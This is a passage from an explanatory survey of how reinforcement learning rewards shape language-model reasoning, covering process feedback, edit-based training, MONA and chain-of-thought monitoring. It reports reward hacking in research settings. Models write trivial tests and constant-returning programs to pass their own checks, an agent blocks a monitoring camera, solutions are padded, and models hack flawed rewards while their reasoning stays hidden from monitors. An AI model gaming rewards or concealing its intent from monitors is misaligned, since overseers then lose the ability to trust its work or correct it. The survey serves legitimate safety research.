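In their setting, every attempt has H steps, and each step earns a true reward that depends on the current state and the action taken. With process feedback, the learner sees the reward for each step. With outcome feedback, it sees only the total, R. The learner then looks for a step reward function r̂ whose totals match the observed ones as closely as possible:

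r̂ = the r that minimises Σ (r(τ) − R)²

The sum runs over all recorded attempts τ, and r(τ) is the total that r assigns to an attempt. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that list the items but give only the total price. Many receipts for different baskets can be enough to do this, though one isn't.

Let J(π) be the true expected total for a model π, and J_r̂(π) the total that the learned rewards predict for it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

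H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡| / δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts and |𝓡| is the number of reward functions the learner considers. The coverage measure C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π uses an action in a state to how often the model that produced the data did.

C concerns single steps instead of whole attempts. Suppose an attempt consists of 20 choices between two options, the choices in the recorded attempts were random, and π always picks the first option. At each step, π picks that option twice as often as it appears in the recorded attempts, so C is 2. But the complete sequence of 20 first options appears only once in about a million random attempts, and a bound based on whole attempts would contain that factor of a million. The theorem avoids it, although seeing only totals adds a factor that is a power of H. To keep the error fixed when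 attempts become ten times as long, the bound requires up to 1,000 times as much data, which is a lot but far less than exponential growth would require.

The proof has to rule out errors that cancel, such as overrating an early step and underrating a later one by the same amount. To do this, it assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, not on how the attempt reached it. If many attempts pass through the same state, the same later steps follow different beginnings. An error in rating the early steps can't be canceled by an error in rating the later ones in all of those combinations, so it shows up in the totals.

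This assumption causes trouble for language models, because the state is normally the whole text so far, so two attempts that differ in one early word never share a state afterward. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related training method, that step coverage then essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts. In the example, C would rise from 2 to about a million. This doesn't refute the theorem's comparison of process and outcome feedback, since both would face the same coverage problem, but the guarantee becomes too weak to be very informative about either.

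The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among those the learner considers, and that the recorded attempts come independently from one fixed model, whereas R1-Zero kept learning from its own new attempts. It addresses how much data a learner needs in principle, not whether a practical training method would find the answer. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the algorithms.

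For oversight, the most restrictive assumption is that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. If each valid step is worth 1, the pen solution 86, 81, $162 has a true total of 1 out of 3, but an answer key gives it full marks. The theorem doesn't cover a learner that receives full marks instead of the true total. It would apply to answer keys if the true reward were defined as 1 for a right final answer and 0 for everything else, but then sound reasoning would earn no reward of its own.

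Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards computed from continuations. They proved that the success rate after a step can be a bad reward, while the change in the success rate is a good one. Suppose half of all attempts at a problem succeed, and the success rate is 0.75 after the first step, still 0.75 after a useless second step, and 1 after the third. The useless step would earn 0.75 if the reward were the success rate, but 0 if it were the change.

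| | Step 1 | Step 2 (useless) | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate after the step | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Change in success rate | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Adding up success rates rewards padding, since each useless step earns another 0.75. If the reward is instead the change in success rate, a useless step earns nothing, and the total is always the final result minus the starting rate, here 1 − 0.5. The model that gets the most right answers therefore maximises this total. For the same reason, this reward can't penalise lucky answers overall. In the earlier table of labels, the false subtraction 86 − 15 = 81 raised the success rate from 0.125 to 1, so it would earn the most credit of any step in that solution.

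### Comparisons from 2026

Recent experiments have mostly found that some reward for reasoning helps small models. In a July 2026 study, for example, Palandye and colleagues trained a very small model on school arithmetic using GRPO, which DeepSeek also used. They tested step rewards alone, answer rewards alone, and three mixes of the two.

| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Right answers (%) |
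|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.73 |
| 90% | 10% | 61.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 57.40 |
| 10% | 90% | 49.30 |
| 0% | 100% | 53.75 |

Accuracy fell as the weight on steps fell, except that a 10% weight did worse than none. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards conflicted. But they report only one figure per mix, so variation between training runs could also be the cause.

DeepSeek's objection to learned scorers doesn't apply to this study, because a program compared each calculation with a reference solution. This method requires a worked solution for every training problem, whereas DeepSeek needed only an answer. The model also learned to pad its solutions. Its reward was the share of its steps that were correct, so adding three easy, correct steps to a solution with two correct steps out of three could raise the reward from 67% to 83%. The researchers penalised solutions more than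 one and a half times as long as the reference, but the model trained on steps alone still exceeded the reference by about 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the one trained on answers.

In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) studied abductive reasoning, finding the best explanation for a set of observations, as a doctor or detective does. They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The reward was the average of three scores: whether the answer was right, how many of the observed details the reasoning covered, and whether it argued from the evidence to the explanation rather than the reverse. A larger language model gave each of the last two scores to the reasoning trace as a whole, so the models received feedback on their reasoning but not on individual steps.

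In one test question, a man gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling, and the model must decide whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only on answers chose the star and wrote that the man had seen its reflection in the water. The model trained on all three scores wrote that people throw coins into fountains, and chose the penny.

On 11 kinds of task that were not in the training data, the combined reward beat answer-only GRPO for every model on every task, by 2.7 percentage points on average. The reasoning also scored better on five measures that training hadn't rewarded, including how often the model considered and eliminated alternatives. Because the weights are equal, a wrong answer with flawless reasoning gets a reward of 0.67, more than the 0.33 for a right answer with the worst possible reasoning. That is reasonable if the judge is reliable,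 but it gives a model a strong incentive to write whatever the judge scores highly. Salimi and colleagues tried to limit this by rejecting criteria that a model could satisfy just by writing more or by hedging.

All of these models are much smaller than R1-Zero. DeepSeek found that its smaller models failed to improve on hard competition problems when rewarded only for answers and format, so it isn't surprising that small models benefit from more detailed feedback. A larger model produces more correct attempts without such feedback and may benefit less from it.

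### What leading systems use

DeepSeek published how it rewarded R1, a leading system, and not all of the rewards were answer-only. It used rules to check answers in mathematics, programming and logic. For general requests, a learned model scored helpfulness from the final response alone, a choice DeepSeek made to interfere less with the reasoning. Another learned model scored safety from the whole output, including the reasoning.

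The approach spread quickly. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a researcher describes R1 as "quite influential" among people working on AI. It is not publicly known whether the strongest models of late 2026 learn from answers alone or also from scores for their steps. DeepSeek expected its method to work wherever a program can reliably check the result, and considered tasks without such a check to be an open problem.

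## Training on small edits to faulty reasoning

A reward is a number, so it can't show a model what it should have written. A person who edits the model's reasoning supplies that text, but the edit helps with only one question. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches by using short edits as training data.

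### How a faulty trace becomes training data

They wanted to make a model obey instructions about how it reasons, such as to reason in Chinese. Reasoning models are bad at this. On *ReasonIF* (2025), the benchmark they used, the best open model tested obeyed in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a question with an instruction and writes a trace and an answer.
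2. A program called the editor finds the first place where the text breaks the instruction.
3. The editor replaces a few tokens there and discards everything after them.
4. The model continues from the replacement.

The editor then checks the new text, and the cycle repeats until the whole trace complies. The researchers throw away any trace that still doesn't comply after ten edits.

To keep each replacement short, the program starts with the first token that differs from what the model wrote. If the model would then return to its original wording, the program adds corrected tokens one at a time until the model continues differently. The average replacement is less than two tokens long.

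In one example, the model has to reason in Chinese and answer in English. It starts reasoning in English, so the editor replaces the opening with a little Chinese. After more replacements, the model keeps reasoning in Chinese, but then it writes the answer in Chinese too. A last edit changes the answer to English.

Simple scripts made the edits for instructions about capital letters, commas and word limits. GPT-5 made those that required understanding the text, such as edits for instructions about the choice of language.

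### What the model learns from

Training makes the replacement more probable at the point where the model went wrong. The quantity to minimise is

loss = average of −log π(y* | s)

Here s is the question and all the text before the edit, y* is the replacement, and π is the probability the model gives it. If training raises the probability of a one-token replacement from 0.02 to 0.5, the loss falls from about 3.9 to about 0.7.

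The model is not trained to reproduce the text it wrote itself. A second loss term, weighted equally, penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour on the text it wrote after each edit.

In the offline version, the researchers collect traces from the untrained model, edit them once and train on that fixed set. In the online version, they keep collecting and editing new traces as the model learns. A model that has learned to start in Chinese no longer needs that edit, so later edits correct the mistakes it still makes.

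### Results

The main experiments used Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Yakovleva and colleagues compared both versions with three other kinds of training. The first used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, to reward the whole trace for obeying the instruction. The second trained the model to imitate complete traces by GPT-5. The third trained it to imitate its own edited traces, including the unedited parts.

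The first three columns give the percentage of traces that followed the instruction. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with no instruction about reasoning.

| Training | Benchmark | Questions from another source | New instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating its own edited traces | 40 | 57 | 5 | 61 |
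| Imitating GPT-5's traces | 92 | 97 | 63 | 43 |
| Reward for the whole trace | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits, offline | 87 | 97 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits, online | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |

Training Qwen to imitate GPT-5 worked well for obedience but lowered its mathematics score by 18 points. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that copying another model's complete traces disrupted the reasoning patterns Qwen used to solve problems. Training on small edits leaves most of those patterns intact, and it lowered the score by only 2 to 4 points.

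The comparison between offline edits and full imitation is especially informative because both use the same edited traces. Suppose a 2,000-token trace contains five replacements of two tokens each. Under full imitation, the replacements make up 0.5% of the training targets, and the rest is text the model would have written anyway. Edit-based training targets only the replacements. The penalty for moving away from the original model can't explain the benchmark gap, since offline training without that penalty still reached 85%.

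That penalty mattered much more for the new instructions, which asked the model to include a draft answer, use labelled sections or compare two approaches. Without it, compliance with these instructions after offline training fell from 68% to 30%. Online training included the penalty but reached only 34%. Yakovleva and colleagues think this is because the later online edits concentrated on the remaining violations of the six training instructions, while the offline set kept the full range of the model's original mistakes. They didn't test this explanation, and the online results varied a lot between training runs.

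### When a reward for the whole trace is enough

The results for each instruction show where the reward fell behind.

| Instruction | No training | Reward for the whole trace | Edits, offline | Edits, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason in a given language | 44 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Use no commas | 26 | 97 | 94 | 99 |
| Include a disclaimer | 7 | 77 | 79 | 94 |
| Stay within a word limit | 0 | 65 | 100 | 99 |
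| Use only capital letters | 0 | 38 | 70 | 96 |
| Write in JSON, a data format | 0 | 0 | 75 | 95 |

The reward did about as well as offline edits on the three instructions that the model already obeyed sometimes, but much worse on the three that it almost never obeyed. This is expected, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, while an edit turns each failed attempt into a usable example.

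Results with a second model, Nemotron, fit this explanation less well. The reward raised its overall compliance only from 8% to 13%, and its compliance with the language instruction stayed at 27%. Offline edits raised overall compliance to 79%, and online edits raised it to 96%.

### Answer-only feedback is missing from the comparison

Yakovleva and colleagues wanted to train a model to follow instructions about how to reason, and their baseline reward was also based on the reasoning. Their experiment therefore compares precise process feedback with coarse process feedback. They didn't test answer-only feedback, which would have been useless here because a right answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned in Chinese. The results are not evidence against DeepSeek's choice to reward right answers when right answers are the goal.

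A smaller experiment did measure the final response. The prompts included rules for the response, such as a list of forbidden words. Online edits taught the model to write a draft, review it against the rules and revise it if necessary. The editor also corrected reviews that had missed a violation. Compliance rose from 85% to 96% on prompts with one rule of a kind used in training, but fell from 93% to 91% on other kinds of rule.

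The model was worse at finding mistakes than at fixing them. Of 631 drafts that broke a rule, it flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so about one faulty draft in nine ended up fixed. Tyen and colleagues had seen the same gap in older models. This experiment had no answer-only baseline either.

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison with answer-only rewards. The researchers used hard mathematics problems, most of which their 4-billion-parameter model had failed at least 64 times in a row. The model compared its failed solution with a reference solution, identified its first wrong step and wrote a replacement. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the text up to and including the replacement, then trained it further with ordinary rewards for right answers.

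On four sets of test problems, the average score was 25.1 before training, 32.0 after answer rewards alone and 34.9 after edits followed by answer rewards. (Yang and colleagues report a larger gain from the edits, 5.5 points, because their averages also include the training problems.) The edits helped, but answer rewards alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained model. The choice of training problems also favoured the edits, since nearly every attempt at those problems had failed.

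### Where a step fails and what should replace it

Suppose a model working on the pen problem has to multiply 12 by 8. It gives "86" a probability of 60%, "98" 36% and the correct "96" only 4%, and it writes 86. Feedback that only locates the error lowers the probability of 86, say to 10%. If the other two rise in proportion, 98 goes to 81% and 96 to 9%, so the model will now usually write 98, which is also wrong. Training on an edit that replaces 86 with 96 raises the probability of the correct number directly.

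Yang and colleagues make this point about process reward models, since penalising a bad step doesn't ensure a good one will replace it. Yakovleva and colleagues likewise distinguish their method from earlier ones that find the faulty step but only adjust the probabilities of the model's own tokens.

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a process reward model to find the first wrong step in a failed solution, then give a partial reward to the steps before it. Averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems, this method beat answer-only GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points for three Qwen models. In an early version, the models learned to split their work into many tiny steps, which made more of the text count as correct. The researchers reduced this by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the error.

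Ye, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Edit, Don't Imitate*, got larger gains without supplying replacements. They trained student models to solve geometry problems from diagrams. A second model, the teacher, was given a failed solution, a correct solution, a description of the diagram and an instruction to correct the failed solution with the smallest possible edits. The teacher never wrote the edits. The program only compared the probabilities that the teacher and student gave to each token in the failed solution. The teacher gave a lower probability than the student to about 2% of the tokens, and training made those tokens less probable. Successful attempts earned the usual reward.

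A 2-billion-parameter model trained this way got 55.4% of problems right, compared with 44.7% when it was rewarded only for correct final answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 69.9% and 66.4%. The teacher had information about the diagram that an answer key doesn't contain, so the location of the edits may not account for the whole gain. Location clearly mattered, though, because training collapsed when the program picked 2% of the tokens at random.

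Locating an error can therefore be enough, probably when the model already has a fair chance of producing a good alternative. Providing a replacement should matter most when it doesn't, as with Qwen and JSON. None of these studies tests this directly, since none varies only whether the model gets a replacement.

Edits have a further advantage if the model continues from them. *PIVOT* (2026) points out that methods that only score tokens leave the faulty continuation in place after an error, so the model sees few examples of how to recover. In Yakovleva and colleagues' procedure, the model writes a new continuation after each edit, and the next edit corrects that continuation.

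### What an editor's mistakes would teach

An editor can miss an error or replace something correct. Suppose an editor working on the pen solution with two cancelling errors (86, 81, $162) misses the multiplication error and changes only 81 to 71. Under the loss used by Yakovleva and colleagues, the model learns that 86 − 15 = 71, which is true, without reinforcing the 86. The method of Yang and colleagues also trains on the text before the replacement, so it would make 12 × 8 = 86 more probable.

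An incorrect replacement does more damage than a misplaced penalty. If the editor changes a correct 96 to 86, training makes the model more likely to write 86. A misplaced penalty would also make 96 less probable, but it wouldn't steer the model towards 86 in particular.

This is a reason to use only the location of an error when correctors are unreliable. In *RLIF* (2023), a human operator takes over when a learner goes wrong, and the decision to step in serves as the training signal, so the method can learn even from operators whose corrections are poor. Wrong locations also do harm. To reduce their number, *CAPO* (2025) combines several critiques of each solution by vote.

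Yakovleva and colleagues had a fairly easy editing task, because a program can check most of their instructions. They name correcting real reasoning errors as a next step, but good edits are harder to get for those errors. Yang and colleagues had a model replace its own mistakes with the reference solution available. When the model continued from these replacements, it solved 80 of 334 hard problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 29 when it continued from the original mistakes. When it produced the replacements without the reference solution, it solved only 47.

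Yang and colleagues kept only the replacement steps from which the model reached a right answer at least once. On a set of 235 problems, this filter raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 5.1% to 7.7%. But it relies on outcome feedback, so a false step can pass it, just as a false step can be labeled correct in *Math-Shepherd*.

Seeing the solution doesn't make a model good at finding errors. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave three Qwen models a worked solution and a faulty partial attempt. The models reached a valid solution 74.5% to 88.5% of the time, but when asked whether such an attempt was correct so far, they flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. Such a model could write good replacements but put them in the wrong places.

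Even verified corrections may not help. In a pilot, Qiu and Agarwal trained two models on corrections that had led to right answers. The models got better at predicting corrections for new questions, but no better at recovering from errors on their own. When the training data was all corrections, average accuracy on five mathematics competitions fell by 7.3 points for one model and 2.4 for the other. The pilot had only 20 to 25 test questions per model, and the untrained models already solved about 90% of them, so an improvement in recovery would have been very hard to detect. These corrections were also full continuations, whereas Yakovleva and colleagues trained on a token or two at a time.

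## Approving each step without rewarding its results (MONA)

Anyone who scores or replaces a reasoning step needs a standard for a good step. Lightman and colleagues had people judge whether each step was valid, while *Math-Shepherd* labelled steps based on the final answers that followed. These standards usually match in arithmetic but differ more in tasks that involve acting in the world, where a reckless investment can still make money.

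Even if an overseer judges every step in advance, ordinary reinforcement learning still rewards steps for their results. It credits each step with its own score plus the rewards that come later, so a step with a mediocre score can become more likely because it leads to high rewards. This is useful if the later rewards can be trusted, but harmful if the step has made them easier to earn without deserving them.

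### The argument for supervising process

In a 2022 essay for Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant, Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for judging steps in advance. They place AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. A process-based system divides a task into pieces that people understand and supervise directly. An outcome-based system learns as a whole from its final results.

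One of their examples is an AI business adviser. An outcome-based adviser would learn from the profits that followed its decisions, while a process-based one would learn to recommend decisions that a human supervisor, with AI tools for research, considers good before anyone acts on them.

They give two main reasons to prefer the process-based version. For many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, nobody can wait for the results. And a capable enough system will eventually find ways to game any measure of results, for example by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. People already trust some things because of how they were made. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

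In their essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on some measure almost always improves its score on that measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced those built from understandable parts. They hope that an advanced process-based system could reject changes that blur the roles of its parts. In a reply to the essay, one reader asked why the system's operators would build in such a rule when they would face strong pressure to improve the final results. DeepSeek's later success with rewarding final answers shows how strong that pressure can be.

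Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, raised a different objection. Each written step is the outcome of thinking that nobody sees, so supervising the steps doesn't reveal the whole process. Byrnes concluded that the useful part of the idea is the rule that the consequences of a real-world action should never affect how training rewards that action.

### What each method reinforces

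In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this rule into a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and tested it. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training credits each action only with its own reward. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer considers how useful the action will be later.

Let sᵢ be the situation at step i and aᵢ the action the model takes. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

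r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ γʲ⁻ⁱ · r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ]

MONA favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

In the first formula, r is the reward for one action, E is an average over what might happen next, and γ sets how much later rewards count. In the second, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Both methods can therefore teach a model to prepare for later steps, but MONA uses the overseer's predictions instead of the rewards that actually follow.

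In an invented example, a model writes tests for a sorting program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the model's reward for the program is the share of its own tests that the program passes. Thorough tests use many unsorted lists. Trivial tests use only a list that is already in order, so a program that returns its input unchanged will pass. Suppose the model's programs pass 60% of thorough tests and all trivial ones, and that later rewards count in full.

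| Overseer's score for thorough and trivial tests | Totals under ordinary reinforcement learning | Tests it reinforces | Tests MONA reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.4 and 1.6 | trivial | thorough |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.4 and 1.8 | trivial | neither |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 1.2 and 1.8 | trivial | trivial |

In the top row, the overseer correctly prefers thorough tests, but ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial ones because they lose 0.2 now and gain 0.4 later. Good step scores alone don't prevent the problem. In the middle row, the overseer hasn't noticed that the trivial tests are bad, but MONA still gives the model no reason to prefer them. It gives a reward when the program passes the tests, but doesn't count that reward towards the choice of tests.

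The bottom row shows what MONA can't fix. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two actions that earn a high reward only in combination. MONA addresses only the multi-step kind. They argue that single actions are easier to evaluate, provided the designer keeps each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

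### Writing tests and then code

The first experiment closely resembled this example. Farquhar and colleagues trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 programming problems and evaluated it on another 500. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Both training methods used the same rewards, and each was run ten times. The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer because it was otherwise already too good at these problems for training to improve it.

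After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had produced strong reward hacking. For a sorting problem, the model repeated a test on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 ten times and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, its programs typically returned a constant. The model trained with MONA used Python's sorting function. It earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models tried the hack during training, so the difference wasn't just that the MONA model never discovered it.

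Since the overseer ignored coverage, this experiment was closest to the middle row of the table. MONA didn't directly reward thorough tests, so the model probably kept writing reasonable ones because it already tended to. If its initial tests had been trivial, this overseer would have given it little incentive to improve them.

The rewards also made the hack unusually attractive. Test scores counted only a tenth as much as program scores, so an overseer who gave trivial tests a zero would have lowered the model's reward by only about 0.1. Each character of code also carried a penalty of 0.002, which added up to between 0.2 and 1.0 for typical programs, so writing a very short program could be worth nearly as much as passing every test.

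Farquhar and colleagues deliberately built environments where hacking was likely, so their results don't show how common it is elsewhere. They also expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two models to collude in an auction. Neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor MONA produced stable collusion, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

### Pushing boxes past a camera

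The second experiment had more steps but a much simpler world, a grid of 4 × 4 squares with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the attempt ends when it detects a box going in or after 50 moves. The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. It can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera, which lets it get both boxes into the hole. An honest solution that took 5 moves would earn 0.95 points, while a cheat that took 15 would earn 1.85.

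The researchers simulated an overseer by calculating the best strategy under a corrected reward, which subtracts a point for the second box. They set each action's approval to the expected future reward from following this strategy after that action. Such an overseer knows exactly what the designer wants, so the researchers also tested approval with random noise added.

The researchers then varied the horizon, which is the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action. A horizon of one step is MONA, and a horizon covering the whole attempt is ordinary reinforcement learning. With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of one and cheated more as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without cheating. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, cheating took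 more steps, so longer horizons were safe. A real designer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest cheat takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks, with ten runs per method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data DeepMind released. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Under MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated. MONA trained it to behave as intended in about as many steps as it took to train a new agent, which is further evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent tries.

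Heath also replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour or cheating, and the difference between their estimates served as approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and mostly used one run per setting. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat. Longer training could make the agent more capable or teach it to exploit the classifiers, as models have exploited learned step scores elsewhere.

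### When approval depends on results

MONA works only if the overseer doesn't base approval on what happens after the step. In the sorting example, suppose the overseer has a fixed copy of the model write the program and approves the tests according to how many the program passes. Trivial tests then get an approval of 1.0 and thorough tests 0.6, so MONA reinforces the trivial ones. In an experiment on loan decisions, MONA stopped a model from using information it was supposed to ignore, but the problem returned when approval depended on how a fixed model completed the task.

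Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide on approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Approval depends on | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | The model can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Whether the overseer expects the step to be useful if the AI continues | The model can't learn steps whose value the overseer doesn't see |
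| What a stronger predictor expects, such as a market where people bet on results | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task, perhaps in a simulation | A step can steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The result when the AI finishes the task in a simulation | The incentives are nearly those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
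| The result when the AI finishes the task in reality | The method is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be the best choice in many cases, and used approval of this kind in their main experiments.

Better predictions don't always make approval safer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA can find the best possible strategy if approval equals the future reward that this strategy would earn. They present this as evidence that MONA need not make a model less capable. But "best" means best according to the measured reward. If that reward is flawed, an overseer who predicted it perfectly and approved steps accordingly would still reinforce steps that exploit the flaw. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step is a good way to do the task, as well as predict the score it will lead to.

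### Good plans that look bad

A model trained with MONA will also fail to learn good plans that the overseer can't recognise in advance. One example is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only afterwards that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so it would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

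In Go, giving up such moves is a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. In most real tasks the measure of success is imperfect, so a baffling plan that earns a high reward could be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which.

A model trained with MONA can do better than its overseer, since it is often easier to recognise a good step than to think of one. Suppose approval for a step is the reward an expert would expect to earn by taking over after it. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained model would then earn at least as much as the expert, because it could improve on the expert's choice at each step.

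Byrnes thinks an AI trained this way could still lose so much capability that it would achieve nothing significant. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it tempers its steel bolts at. To reward this properly, the overseer must be able to pick it out from perhaps a million similar proposals, most of them useless. That may require repeating much of the design work. Steps that gather information are even harder to judge. If the AI asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety, the overseer can't tell whether the AI needs the document or already knows its contents.

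Farquhar and colleagues allow the model to explain its reasons before the overseer decides, but warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely, since the model may learn to give persuasive reasons instead of true ones. Byrnes expects such explanations to drift towards disinformation wherever overseers can't check them, but considers this much less dangerous than an AI learning to manipulate people into helping it escape.

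Byrnes agrees that MONA solves the narrow problem of training that reinforces harmful actions nobody has noticed, but says it may not prevent a model from acquiring harmful long-term goals in other ways. To predict what an overseer will approve, a model has to think about the future, and it may come to care about that future. As long as the resulting goals lead to steps the overseer likes, training won't remove them. Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, and cautions that the argument may not apply to language models. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that a model won't do it.

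In 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA advised against using it to train the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They recommend it when people can't rely on catching and correcting the problem themselves, including with much more capable systems and on tasks where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

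## How rewards change what a model writes in its reasoning

MONA's overseer reads a step to judge how useful it will be. People also read a model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing, such as whether it is solving a programming problem or just getting past the tests. They often have a second language model, called a monitor, do the reading. Monitorability is how well a person or monitor can tell what the model is doing from its written reasoning. It matters for correction because nobody can correct a step that the written reasoning leaves out.

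*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. One common precaution is to reward only the answer and leave the reasoning ungraded. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) supports this policy, as it found that penalising a model's bad thoughts can lead it to hide them. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that penalties on answers alone can also alter the reasoning.

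### Rewards that contradict the task

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models, grading only their answers and not their reasoning. Both models in a pair started from the same model and used the same prompts. The control received a reward that matched the task, while the other model received one that contradicted it. Any systematic difference between their reasoning therefore came from the reward. Many earlier tests instead planted a hint in the prompt, so a monitor could succeed just by noticing that the reasoning mentioned the hint.

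There were three tasks, and each prompt stated what the model was supposed to do.

| Task | Intended reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an instruction within a word limit | For staying within the limit | For exceeding it |
| Score two responses that people had liked equally | For scores close to 0.5 each | For scores close to 0.9 for Google's Gemini and 0.1 for Anthropic's Claude |
| Solve a programming problem | For passing all ten tests | For passing at least one test and failing at least one |

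An answer counted as a hack if it earned more under the flawed reward than under the intended one. Yan and Hewitt used three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano, and trained each one three times for every combination of reward and task. By the end of training, the models trained on the flawed reward hacked at an average rate of 0.87, compared with 0.05 for the controls. The programming task was the hardest to hack, with a rate of 0.62. On that task, the controls also produced some partly correct programs, which counted as hacks.

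The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the prompt, the stated goal and the reasoning, but not the answer. It classified the model as pursuing either the stated goal or a different one. On average it flagged only 18% of the hacks.

A monitor that flagged everything would catch every hack, so Yan and Hewitt also used a score from *Monitoring Monitorability* that takes false alarms into account:

score = min(1, F / R) × √(N₁ · N₀)

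F is the share of hacks that the monitor flags. N₁ is the share of the flawed-reward model's honest answers that the monitor leaves unflagged, and N₀ is the same share for all of the control's answers. R corrects for hacks that would have happened anyway. It equals (h₁ − h₀) / h₁, where h₁ is the hack rate of the flawed-reward model and h₀ is that of the control.

On the programming task, gpt-oss-20b's hack rate was 0.67 with the flawed reward and 0.15 without it, so R is about 0.78. A monitor that flagged 39% of the hacks and left 90% of each model's other answers unflagged would score 0.39 / 0.78 × 0.9 = 0.45. The actual average score over all tasks and models was 0.13.

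A better monitor helped only when the reasoning contained something to detect. GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker monitor, averaged 0.04. GPT-5.6 Luna, the stronger monitor, did better on the word limit and programming tasks but not on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini.

### Why the reasoning stayed on the stated task

On the word limit task, the models wrote answers up to three times the permitted length, even though their reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. Yan and Hewitt think this happened because a model reasons mainly about what is in its prompt, and the prompt contained the task but not the reward.

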